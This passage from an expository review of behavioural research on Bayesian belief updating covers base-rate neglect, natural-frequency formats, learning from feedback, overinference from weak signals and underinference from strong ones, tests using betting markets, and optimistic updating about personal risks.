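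Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) made this objection in a reply with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They simulated people who knew only a few cases of each kind and predicted from them with a simple rule. Two cases per person were enough to reproduce the group's accuracy. The spread of the students' answers also fitted this account better than the idea that every student knew the whole distribution.

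Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish tested the two accounts in 2009 by using each answer a person gave to generate that person's next question. If people are Bayesian, the answers in a long chain should come to follow the person's own prior distribution. The results contradicted the model in which people rely on only a few remembered cases, and suggested that individuals know a good deal about these distributions. The original experiment could not have shown this because each student made only one prediction per topic.

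### Ignoring the base rate

Averaging people's estimates cancels out errors in different directions, but not a mistake that most people share. Many people make the same mistake in the taxicab problem, which Kahneman and Tversky devised in 1972. In a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says it was Green. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Green?

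The prior odds that the cab was Green are 15 to 85. The witness's report is four times as probable if the cab was Green (80%) as if it was Blue (20%), so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, a probability of about 41%.

When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel gave people this problem, the most common answer was 80%, given by 36% of them. That answer matches the witness's accuracy but ignores how rare Green cabs are. About 10% came close to the right answer, and about 5% made the opposite mistake, ignoring the witness and answering 15%. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) reviews these results and an earlier experiment that can be interpreted even though nobody knows how strong the evidence is.

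In that 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions of men who were either engineers or lawyers. One of them, Jack, was a careful, conservative man of 45 with no interest in politics and a liking for carpentry and mathematical puzzles. Some people read that the descriptions had been drawn at random from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The rest read that the set had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

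Nobody can say exactly how much more typical of an engineer Jack's hobbies are. But the likelihood ratio people have in mind is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's odds are divided by the other's. The odds that Jack is an engineer should be (70/30) / (30/70), or about 5.4, times as high in the second group. If people in the first group think the chance is 50%, people in the second should say about 84%. Averaged over Jack and four similar descriptions, the actual answers were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. In the log-odds equation, these averages imply that people gave the prior a weight of only about 0.12.

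Kahneman and Tversky argued that people had judged only how closely each description resembled a typical engineer. Other psychologists suggested that a vivid portrait distracts people from dull statistics. Bar-Hillel thought neither explanation was sufficient, since both the base rate and the witness's accuracy are plain percentages in the taxicab problem. She thought people regard the base rate as less relevant because a figure for all the cabs in the city does not seem to be about this particular cab.

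The order of presentation also affects how much people use base rates. When Jon Krosnick and colleagues repeated the study of engineers and lawyers in 1990 with the base rate first, the average answer was 53% in both groups. When they put the description first, the averages were 57% and 39%, which implies a weight of about 0.43 on the base rate. If people always ignored priors, the order would not have made this difference.

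### Doctors and test results

Doctors make the same mistake, even though they regularly interpret uncertain evidence. In 1982 the physician David Eddy described a problem about mammograms that he had posed to doctors. In the problem, about 1% of the women have breast cancer, the test detects roughly 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has about an 8% chance of having cancer, but most of the doctors in Eddy's informal sample put it at about 75%.

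Steurer, Fischer and colleagues (2002), in *Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners*, questioned 263 Swiss doctors, most of them with many years of experience, just before a lecture on evidence-based medicine. One question described a disease that affects 1% of the population and a test that is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy people. It asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the disease, with three options: below 25%, about 50% and nearly 100%. The correct figure is 16%, but only 22% of the doctors chose the lowest option, and 56% chose nearly 100%.

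When asked for definitions, 76% of these doctors picked the right one for a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive), and 61% did so for its positive predictive value (the share of people with positive results who are sick). Many who knew the difference still treated one quantity as the other.

Steurer and colleagues then described a woman with symptoms that indicate cancer of the womb in 10% of cases, and gave her a positive ultrasound scan. They compared each doctor's estimates of the probability of cancer before and after the scan to calculate how strong the doctor took the evidence to be. Doctors who learned only that the scan was positive treated it as having a likelihood ratio of 9. Those who also received its sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) treated it as 6, although the figures supplied imply 2. A third group read that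 a positive result is twice as frequent in women with the cancer as in women without it, and their median was 3. A ratio of 9 raises the probability from 10% to 50%, while a ratio of 2 raises it to 18%. The base rate was the same for all three groups, and the plainer description of the evidence removed much of the error.

### The size of the neglect

The taxicab problem and the medical questions are single puzzles with memorable wrong answers, so urn tasks give a better measure of how much people generally neglect priors. Benjamin (2018) reviewed these experiments in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* and concluded that people give too little weight to both priors and new evidence.

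In 14 papers where people saw a single sample, the average weight on the log prior odds was 0.61. The average was 0.43 in the six papers that paid people for accuracy, so carelessness from lack of a reward probably doesn't explain why people underweight the prior. Eight other experiments presented several samples and asked for a new probability after each one. When each answer is treated as the prior for the next, the average weight in these experiments is 0.88.

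In the taxicab problem, a person who judged the witness correctly but gave the base rate a weight of 0.61 would answer 58%. The answer would be 65% with a weight of 0.43 and 46% with a weight of 0.88. These answers are all too high, but well below the famous 80%. People often neglect base rates completely in a few well-known puzzles, but partial neglect is typical of the wider literature. Jonathan Koehler similarly concluded in a 1996 review that people almost always use base rates to some extent.

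Estimates of the weight people give to the prior can be badly wrong if they don't allow for mistakes about the evidence. In 1992, Dale Griffin and Tversky asked people how likely it was that a coin favoured heads rather than tails. The coin landed on its favoured side 60% of the time, and people knew the prior probability that it favoured heads and the number of heads in ten spins. With a prior of 67% and nine heads, the correct posterior is 98%, but the median answer was 90%. If people judged the spins correctly, this answer implies a weight of −1.5 on the prior, as though a favourable prior had counted against the hypothesis. Benjamin and colleagues instead used trials with even prior odds to estimate how people judged the spins. This gives a weight of 0, which means that people ignored the prior.

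### When supporting evidence lowers belief

Giving the prior too little weight has an odd consequence, which Benjamin and colleagues derive from the log-odds equation. Suppose someone treats new evidence correctly but gives the prior a weight a that is less than 1. Belief in a hypothesis then rises only if

log likelihood ratio > (1 − a) × log prior odds

When the person already considers the hypothesis more likely than not, the right-hand side is positive, and supporting evidence that falls below it makes them less confident. With a prior of 90% and a weight of 0.61 on the prior, the likelihood ratio must be above about 2.4 to raise their confidence. A ratio of 2 in favour of the hypothesis lowers their belief from 90% to 88%, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 95%.

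A person who neglects base rates loses some of their earlier confidence whenever they update, and weak evidence does not replace what they have lost. For example, a patient with a 5% chance of having a disease might test negative on a test that is 90% accurate. If the patient ignores base rates completely, they will now put the chance of disease at 10%, twice what it was before the reassuring result.

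Griffin and Tversky did not point out this pattern, but their results show it. When the prior probability that the coin favoured heads was 90%, six heads in ten spins should have raised it to 95%, and seven to 98%. The median answers were 70% and 85%. Five heads in ten is no evidence either way, so the probability should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. Underinference alone cannot explain these drops, because someone who gives favourable evidence too little weight should still raise their estimate slightly or leave it unchanged.

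Bar-Hillel found something similar with urns. Eight of ten urns held mostly blue beads, and the other two held mostly red. Someone drew four beads from one urn, and three were blue. This should have raised the probability that the urn was mostly blue from 80% to 97%. The most common answer was 75%, the proportion of blue beads in a mostly blue urn, but only 14 of the 54 people gave it. Bar-Hillel did not report the average.

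Benjamin and colleagues also apply their model to a long series of observations, in which each piece of evidence gets full weight when it arrives and loses some each time another follows. With a weight of 0.88 on the prior, a piece of evidence keeps only 28% of its influence after ten more arrive, and an endless run of equally strong evidence never counts for more than about eight pieces at full weight. Someone who reasoned this way would never become certain of anything and would always be swayed by the latest news. A company whose customers already think well of it might do better to withhold mildly good news. These are predictions of the model, which assumes that people forget nothing and treat each day's belief as the next day's prior.

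### Changing the format

Some psychologists attribute people's errors to the way the problems are presented. As Jacobs (2021) recounts in *On the Significance of Information*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that the mind did not evolve to handle percentages, because people and animals encounter events one at a time. A doctor in a society without statistics would remember how many patients had a symptom and how many of those were ill. Entering binary numbers into a pocket calculator built for decimal ones would produce nonsense, but that would not show that the calculator cannot multiply.

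Gigerenzer and Hoffrage rewrote the mammogram problem in what they called natural frequencies. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. Of those 10, 8 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive (8 + 95) have cancer, or about 8%. In their study, 46% of people solved problems in this form, compared with 16% when the same information came as probabilities.

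Replacing percentages with counts is not enough. A report could say that 800 out of 1,000 women with cancer test positive, as do 96 out of 1,000 women without it. These are frequencies, but both groups are the same size, so the reader has to factor in the base rate separately. In natural frequencies, the 8 true positives and 95 false positives already reflect how rare the disease is, so the reader can ignore the base rate and still get the right answer.

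This makes the improvement hard to interpret. It could mean that people have a sound method that needs the right input, or only that one addition and one division are easier than the full calculation. The benefit is also smaller than the first study suggested. In 2017, McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 studies with 9,611 participants, allowing for differences in method and in the people tested. They estimated that in the simplest kind of study, 4% of people solve the problem when given probabilities and 24% when given natural frequencies. A diagram or other visual aid added 22 or 23 percentage points in both formats.

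Natural frequencies increase the success rate sixfold, but three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) examined the calculations of people who were given natural frequencies. Many converted the frequencies back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder formula. Weber and colleagues link this to German schools, which teach students to solve such problems with probabilities. Students may fall back on the method they have practised, or suspect that simple counting is not proper mathematics.

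The public may gain even less from natural frequencies. Major organisations recommend them for explaining test results to patients, but according to Pighin et al. (2016) they help at most a fifth of patients and other users of health services. Only one earlier study had reported a substantial benefit for such people, and when Pighin et al. repeated it, they traced the result to how the answers had been scored.

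### Learning from feedback

If people are better at learning how often things happen than at using stated percentages, experience might correct base-rate neglect. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tested this with a repeated version of the taxicab problem. A computer picked one of 100 projects, of which 15 were successes and 85 were failures, and then showed a test result that was right 80% of the time. People stated the probability of success for a positive result and for a negative one, and then learned whether the project was a success. They did this for 200 rounds, with a record of past rounds on the screen and a chance of winning $25 that depended on their accuracy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of success is 41% after a positive result and 4% after a negative one.

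Half of the 128 participants knew the base rate and the accuracy of the test. The other half did not, so they could only guess at first and then learn from the results. In the first round, 56% of the informed group answered 80% and 20%, which is complete neglect, and fewer than 5% gave the Bayesian answers. (The second figure is also an example of evidence backfiring. These people thought that a project with a 15% chance of success had a 20% chance after failing a test.)

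Over 200 rounds, the informed group's average answer for a positive result fell from 64% to 54%. The uninformed group reached 46%, which was closer to the correct answer, even though only the informed group had the numbers needed to calculate it. The difference came entirely from informed participants who had completely neglected the base rate in the first round. The rest of the informed group ended up about as accurate as the uninformed group.

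Esponda and colleagues suspected that people were overconfident because they had been given the numbers. Someone without the numbers knows that their first answer is a guess, but someone who has read that the test is 80% accurate may think they have solved the problem and see no reason to study the results. To check this, the researchers told a new group after the first round that their answers were wrong, without giving the right ones. This brought the final average down to 43%, and people who had begun by ignoring the base rate completely learned as well as the others, which showed that they could learn from the feedback.

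In another version, people could lock in their answers at any point and stop paying attention, but they could not leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who did not know them. Esponda and colleagues also tried showing people a running table of how often projects had succeeded after each result.

| Condition | Average answer for a positive result after 200 rounds |
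|---|---|
| Knew the numbers | 54% |
| Knew the numbers and heard that their first answers were wrong | 43% |
| Knew the numbers and saw a running table | 44% |
| Did not know the numbers | 46% |
| Did not know the numbers, but saw a running table | 41% |
| Bayes' rule | 41% |

Using a simple model of learning, Esponda and colleagues estimated that overconfidence in the first answer and inattention to the results held back learning about equally. They found further support in an unrelated voting problem, which people also tend to misread. When they described the options in a more complicated way, people were less sure of their first answers, and knowing the numbers no longer held back their learning. On this account, an error persists when it comes from a mental model that feels complete but leaves something out, and people are more likely to correct a mistake if the problem seemed hard from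 the start.

People can learn the right answer without understanding why it is right. At the end of the main experiment, everyone received a new problem with a different base rate and test accuracy. People who had known the numbers all along now did better than those who had not, so some of them had learned more than a pair of percentages, but a fair amount of base-rate neglect remained. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) tested a more basic requirement, that belief should rise after a positive signal and fall after a negative one. Most people violated it at first, then learned to follow it through feedback. When the numbers changed, only half of those who had learned it still followed it.

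## How far new evidence moves belief

Base-rate neglect is a mistake about the prior. To test how people treat evidence, experimenters usually start them at even odds, so that only b, the weight on the evidence, matters. Since the 1960s, most of these experiments have found underinference, meaning that people change their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. But the evidence in them was nearly always fairly strong, and when researchers tried much weaker evidence, people overinferred.

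### The bookbag-and-poker-chips task

In a well-known early form of the urn task, which Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bookbag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter draws 12 chips from a bag picked at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue.

Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip has a ratio of 3/7. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the eight red ones, and the remaining four multiply the odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answer between 70% and 80%, and he called this underreaction conservatism. An answer of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Since log 3 is about 0.32 times log 30, a person who gives that answer has treated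 the evidence as about a third as strong as it is.

Benjamin found the same error, underinference, throughout the later literature. His review covers 500 treatment blocks (sets of experimental conditions) from 21 papers. In these experiments, people chose between two hypotheses using signals that had two possible values and were equally likely to be right whichever hypothesis was true. Underinference was by far the more common error, even with small samples, and it was worse when each signal was more informative. Benjamin was surprised by how one-sided the evidence was. Economists who model overconfident investors typically assume that people read too much into their own information, but he suggests that assuming they read too little into it would be more realistic.

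He discusses three main theories of why this happens. People may misjudge how much samples vary, for instance by thinking a large sample is as unreliable as a small one. They may generally change their minds too little. Or they may avoid stating probabilities near 0% or 100%, in which case their beliefs could be more accurate than their answers. But underinference also appears in people's choices. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found that people chose as if they had missed 28% of the signals. Someone who misses that many and reads the rest correctly moves, on average, 72% as far in log odds as they should.

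These findings are hard to reconcile with financial markets, where prices seem to swing more than the news justifies. They also don't show how people respond to a single weak signal, because in every paper in Benjamin's set where people saw only one signal, it was right at least 60% of the time.

### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, filled this gap with a theory and several tests of it. The theory starts from the observation that people often know which direction news should move their beliefs, but not how far. An employee whose manager praises her work knows that her chance of promotion has gone up. If she had no idea by how much, she could only raise her estimate by an amount typical of good news, which would be too much if the manager praises everyone and too little if the praise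 was a serious hint. If she has a rough idea of the right amount, she should still adjust it part of the way towards the typical amount, because she knows it is rough.

Augenblick and colleagues define the strength of a signal, S, as the size of its log likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. They assume that people's estimates of S are right on average but noisy. If the logarithms of both the strengths and the errors follow Gaussian curves, the average perceived strength is

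perceived strength = k × S^β

where β is the variance of log strength divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. An exact estimate gives β = 1, and a useless one gives β = 0, so that every signal seems equally strong. The constant k depends on how strong people expect signals to be. This is the same calculation as combining a noisy view with a learned prior, except that people apply it to the strength of the evidence.

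People who shrink their estimates in this way may be correctly using Bayes' rule to allow for their own imprecision. However, Augenblick and colleagues prove that any rule that moves a reasonable estimate part of the way towards a middle value will produce overinference from weak signals and underinference from strong ones. The pattern therefore does not show that people shrink their estimates by the right amount.

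Their first experiment, Study 1a, had 500 online participants. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds by the same number, so the card's suit always made one deck more likely. Participants then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact proportions hard to work out. Across 12 rounds, the chance that the suit indicated the correct deck ranged from 50.5% to 95.3%.

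Nearly everyone revised their beliefs in the right direction. They revised them too much when the card was right less than 60% of the time and too little when it was right at least two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The best-fitting values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76.

A weak card that is right 55% of the time has a strength of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The formula gives a perceived strength of 0.88 × 0.20^0.76, or 0.26, so the posterior odds are about 1.3 to 1 and the answer is 56% instead of 55%. A strong card that is right 95% of the time has a strength of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The formula gives a perceived strength of 2.00, so the posterior odds are 7.4 to 1 and the answer is 88% instead of 95%.

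| How often the card is right (also the Bayesian answer) | True strength | Perceived strength | Weight on evidence (b) | Answer from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.045 | 2.25 | 51% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 56% |
| 64% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 64% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 76% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 | 0.68 | 88% |

No single value of b fits these answers. The log-odds equation with a fixed weight b describes behaviour fairly well only over a narrow range of evidence strengths. Earlier researchers used strengths at which b is below 1, and the new results agree with theirs where the two overlap.

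People's mistakes with weak signals look tiny as probabilities, but they affect what people do. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards, the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. People also reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, as Griffin and Tversky had found. This helps explain why Edwards's participants were so conservative. Under the fitted curve, a single signal as strong as his 12 chips would get a weight of about 0.66, twice the weight implied by an answer of 75%.

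If imprecise estimates cause the pattern, it should be weaker in people whose estimates are more precise. Researchers can't observe that precision directly, but indirect measures support this prediction. The pattern was stronger in people whose answers varied more, in people who scored lower on a short test of reflective thinking, and in the early rounds, before people had much practice.

Study 1b varied the prior by showing another 500 people two, three or four decks, only one of them green, so the prior probability of green was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The pattern was the same, with β = 0.61 and a switch from overinference to underinference at cards that were right 68% of the time. People gave the prior a weight of about 0.94 to 0.98, so base-rate neglect could not have produced the result.

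### Basketball

People might handle familiar evidence better than a task with 1,665 cards, which resembles a maths exam. For Study 2, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 fans of the NBA, the American professional basketball league. The fans read about a game between two unnamed teams with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters, and learned each team's chance of winning. They then read whether the next team to have the ball scored two points or missed, and gave a new probability. They did this four times for each quarter. The researchers compared their answers with estimates from a public calculator based on past games.

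A basket in the last quarter is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first, because the other team has less time to answer it. The fans knew this but underestimated the difference. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times their proper weight and events in the fourth less than two-thirds of it, and the switch from too much to too little came in about the third quarter. Familiarity with the game did not make them more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. The estimate of β was 0.41, lower than with the cards, possibly because a basketball game is more complicated than a deck.

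The middle value, where people switch from over- to underinference, also differed. It was a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the cards in Study 1a and about 1.2 in the fitted values for basketball. The theory doesn't specify this value in advance, though it makes sense for fans to expect weaker evidence from one basket than card players expect from one card. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they have only a general account of where the value comes from. Their theory therefore predicts that the weight will fall as signals in a given setting get stronger, but not which signals people will overinfer from.

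### A test for markets

Nobody knows the correct probability that a team will win or that share prices will rise, so researchers cannot calculate b from market prices. In 2021, Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that does not require knowing that probability. It compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls.

Let π be someone's current probability for an event and π′ their probability after the next piece of news. The movement is the squared change, (π′ − π)². The uncertainty is π × (1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. A Bayesian with a correct model of the situation cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction, since if they did they should change it now. The average of π′ over all the news that might arrive is therefore π. From this it follows that

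average movement = average of π′² − π²

average fall in uncertainty = (π − π²) − (π − average of π′²) = average of π′² − π²

For a Bayesian, the expected movement in belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process produces the news. Movement is the squared change in probability, and uncertainty is the probability multiplied by one minus itself. Suppose a team leads by one score, two more scores are to come, and either team is equally likely to make each of them. The leading team has a 75% chance of winning. The next score will either settle the game, raising that chance to 100%, or tie it, lowering the chance to 50%. The movement is 0.25², or 0.0625, in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.1875 and will become either 0 or 0.25, an average of 0.125, so its expected fall is also 0.0625.

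Someone who overinfers changes their belief too much for what they learn. If their belief rises from 50% to 53% and then returns to 50%, the movement (the sum of the squared changes) is 0.0018, but they are as uncertain as before. This can happen to a Bayesian too, but over many games a Bayesian's total movement should match the total uncertainty removed. Someone who underinfers moves too little for the uncertainty removed.

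Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to about 260,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair, where more than five million trades implied probabilities of winning in football, basketball, baseball, ice hockey and American football. They used the time left as a stand-in for the strength of the news, because news generally gets stronger as a game goes on. In every sport, probabilities moved too much early in the game and too little later, though in ice hockey they moved too much again at the very end. In basketball, the switch from too much to too little came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it had come for the fans. When Augenblick and colleagues divided the games into 24 periods and plotted average movement against the average fall in uncertainty, the slopes ranged from about 0.8 for basketball to 0.95 for ice hockey, compared with 1 for a Bayesian.

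They found a similar pattern in options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The price of an option depends on where traders think the index will be on a fixed date, so a set of options implies probabilities for different ranges of returns. The data ran from 1996 to 2018 and covered 955 expiry dates. Months before expiry, a day's news reveals almost nothing about where the index will end up, yet the implied probabilities moved back and forth. In roughly the last ten trading days, they moved no more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and often less. The slope was 0.68. Traders may pay extra for options that pay out in bad times, which would make bad outcomes look more likely than traders believe they are. Correcting for this raised the slope only to 0.73.

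The market results are weaker evidence about individual minds than the experiments are. A price combines the beliefs of many people and gives most influence to those who trade. Excess movement can also have other causes, including base-rate neglect. A Bayesian with a mistaken model of the game would also fail the test. Still, a different error could explain the results only if it changed direction as the end approached, in both sports and finance.

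### Attention and irrelevant details

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that limited attention may be one reason people estimate strength imprecisely. In one version of their model, a signal has several components, and its log strength is their average. A person who notices only some of them has a β equal to the share noticed. More complicated signals should then make people less sensitive to strength. β fell from 0.76 to 0.56 in a variant of the card task where the two decks were not mirror images.

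Cuimin Ba, Aislinn Bohren and Alex Imas replicated many of the card results and gave attention a larger role. In their 2024 account, people first form a simplified picture of the problem from whatever stands out, then process that picture imprecisely. When there are many possible answers, people concentrate on the few that the news brings to mind and overreact. When there are only two, they can consider both, and imprecise processing usually makes them underreact. This would help explain why findings from simple laboratory tasks and financial markets had seemed to contradict each other.

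*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) extends this to signals whose strength depends on several features. If people are insensitive to one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as with the cards. But insensitivity to one feature can make people too sensitive to another, and then they may overreact to both weak and strong signals.

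For example, suppose that each chip drawn from a bag is right 55% of the time, which is worth 0.2 in log odds, but someone assumes it is worth 0.4, the value of a more typical chip. If there is one more red chip than blue, they will put the probability at 60% when it should be 55%. If there are ten more, they will put it at 98% when it should be 88%. They ignore how weak each chip is, so they give too much weight to the number of chips. Bastianello and Imas report a series of experiments that support their model. If they are right, the rule that people underinfer from strong evidence depends on what makes the evidence strong.

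At the other extreme, some evidence carries no information. In Study 1a, a few participants saw cards from decks with identical contents, and 96% of them correctly answered 50%. But they had started at 50%, so someone who ignored everything they knew would have given the same answer.

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, ran an experiment that made it possible to tell the difference. They gave 379 people in Siena ten rounds of evidence about which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each round had a 45% chance of producing a clue that named the culprit, a 30% chance of one that named the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of one that named neither. Participants knew these figures. A clue that named neither suspect was equally likely whoever was guilty, so it should not have changed their beliefs about who was guilty. Participants read an example of such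 a clue beforehand, in which an artist had sketched both suspects from eyewitness descriptions but the portraits looked too much alike to help.

Some participants read the same story but, instead of the empty clues, saw a message that there was no new information. Others did an equivalent task with urns, in which white balls carried no information.

| Version | Changed their answer after an empty signal | Average size of change |
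|---|---|---|
| Story with empty clues | 76% | 14 percentage points |
| Urn with white balls | 64% | 10 percentage points |
| Story with "no new information" messages | 62% | 5 percentage points |

After an empty clue, many participants went back to exactly 50%, even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. Of the people who read the story with empty clues, 37% were best described as updating roughly as Bayes' rule requires after real clues and returning to 50% after empty ones. The share was 22% for the urns and 9% for the story with explicit messages. When a real clue followed, people who had gone back to 50% generally updated from there rather than from their earlier belief, so they had not just misreported a belief they still held.

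No weight on the evidence can explain this return to 50%, because there is no evidence to weigh, as with Griffin and Tversky's five heads in ten spins. The log-odds equation gives 50% here if the weight on the prior drops to zero for one round.

The resets almost disappeared when the story contained explicit messages, so the experiment does not show that stories in general cause them. Exact resets were somewhat more frequent with the story than with the urns at every level of earlier evidence, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Earlier urn experiments had disagreed about the effect of neutral samples. One in 1977 found that they pulled people's estimates towards 50%, while one in 2004 found that people mostly ignored them.

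Participants also overreacted to clues that did name a suspect. These clues had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as a card that is right 60% of the time. At that strength, the curve fitted to the card results shows slight overinference.

### Doubting the information

All these comparisons assume that participants believe what the experimenter tells them about the decks, bags and clues. *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) works out what a Bayesian would do if they had doubts. For example, a text from a sibling's number asking for money is probably genuine if the sibling often texts, but may look like a scam if the sibling nearly always phones, even if a genuine text would be equally good evidence of need in both cases.

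In Noor and Yang's model, a person has a degree of trust τ in the stated information and an alternative theory of where the signal came from. They apply Bayes' rule to a blend of the two:

likelihood used = τ × stated likelihood + (1 − τ) × likelihood under the alternative

Suppose the doubter's initial trust in the stated likelihoods, τ, is 0.9, and that if those likelihoods are wrong, the signal appears half the time whatever the truth is. With stated likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 and even starting odds, a trusting Bayesian answers 80%. The doubter uses 0.77 and 0.23 and answers 77%. If the stated likelihoods are instead 0.08 and 0.02, their ratio is still 4, so the trusting Bayesian still answers 80%. The doubter now uses 0.122 and 0.068 and answers 64%, because seeing a signal that was supposed to be rare lowers their trust in the stated likelihoods from 90% to 47%.

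An experimenter who knew only the stated likelihoods would conclude that this person underinfers. Noor and Yang prove that an uninformative alternative like this one never leads to overinference. Overinference requires an alternative that makes the signal more informative than the experimenter says it is.

People who suspect that evidence is moderately informative, whatever its stated accuracy, can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose someone in Study 1a puts 80% weight on the stated accuracy of the cards and 20% on the possibility that they are right 64% of the time. This person would answer 57% after a card described as right 55% of the time, and 89% after one described as right 95% of the time. The fitted curve gives 56% and 88%. The two differ clearly only for very weak cards. After a card described as right 50.5% of the time, this person would answer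 53%, while the curve gives 51%. That difference is evidence against these particular assumptions, but not against the general idea that people doubt the stated accuracy.

Noor and Yang's test is to make a signal rarer without changing its likelihood ratio. Only the ratio matters in the theory of Augenblick and colleagues, and in the log-odds equation with any weights, so people's answers should change only if they doubt the information they receive. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Tashfeen Saeed in which people updated less, on average, when the signal was rarer. They also cite one by E. Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in the information they received.

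These results favour doubt as the explanation, but not conclusively, because people may find it harder to compare 0.08 with 0.02 than 0.8 with 0.2. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by removing the grounds for doubt, for example by letting people count and draw the chips themselves. People should then give Bayesian answers if doubt was the cause, but not if they misjudge the strength of evidence.

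Researchers could also estimate a person's trust and alternative theory from their answers to some signals, then predict their answers to other signals from the same source. In Noor and Yang's model, both have to stay fixed as the stated likelihoods change. Without that requirement, a theorist could make almost anyone look Bayesian by picking a new alternative for every answer. Noor and Yang show that someone who violates the condition behind the requirement could be led into a series of trades that is certain to lose money.

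Asking people to bet on which process produced a signal would give the most direct evidence, but usually nobody can settle the bet because the alternative exists only in the person's head. Experimenters can instead give people rival models of a signal and observe how they weigh them. Participants in *Weighting Models* often weighed them with a systematic bias, and frequently became more certain of one hypothesis whatever the data were. A Bayesian cannot do this, because a belief that would rise after any possible evidence should already be higher.

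## Updating that favours welcome or familiar conclusions

Participants in the card and urn experiments had no reason to want one answer more than another, but in everyday life people usually do. They hope they are healthy and clever, and that the policies they support work. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when such wishes distort a judgment, and confirmation bias when people seek or interpret evidence in a way that favours what they already believe.

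Under Bayes' rule, the weight given to evidence should not depend on how welcome it is, because utility does not enter into the likelihood ratio. A patient's dread of cancer may affect the choice of treatment, but it should not affect how far a scan result moves the odds. In the log-odds equation, the weight b should therefore be the same for good and bad news.

Prior belief, however, may affect how someone reads ambiguous evidence. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 70% chance that a colleague dislikes her. She expects 80% of his remarks to be rude if he does and 20% if he does not. She half hears a remark that would have sounded the same whether or not it was rude. She should conclude that it was probably rude (62%), but her belief that he dislikes her should stay at 70%, because she has learned nothing new about him. If she remembers the remark as rude and later counts it as evidence with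 a likelihood ratio of 4, her belief will rise to 90%. This is an error because she has used her prior twice, first to interpret the remark and then to update on it. The economists Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson showed in 2019 that the same ambiguous evidence can convince people of opposite conclusions if they store only their interpretations of it.

### Good and bad news about personal risks

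In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people in a brain scanner how likely they were to experience each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each answer, participants saw the average risk for someone in similar circumstances. In a second session, they estimated all 80 risks again.

People revised their estimates more when the average was better than they had estimated. They moved about 0.72 points for each percentage point between their first estimate and the average when the news was good, and 0.33 when it was bad. All 19 people showed this asymmetry. They remembered the bad figures as well as the good ones, so forgetting did not explain it. In people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire, activity in part of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of bad surprises less closely, though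 19 people is a small sample for comparing personalities.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how far these people should have moved. An average is not a personal risk, and a non-smoker can reasonably expect to stay below the average for lung cancer. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, compared people's revisions with a Bayesian standard. They divided the odds a person gives for themselves by the odds the same person gives for an average person. This ratio measures what people think they know about their own case, and it should stay the same when they learn the true average:

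new personal odds = odds for the true average × (old personal odds / old odds for the average)

Suppose someone puts their own risk of robbery at 10% and the average risk at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, and their estimate of their own risk should fall to about 7% (odds of 3/7 × (1/9)/(2/3), or 1 to 14). But under the original method, the 30% figure counts as bad news because it is higher than their personal estimate of 10%, so the correct response is scored as a move in the wrong direction.

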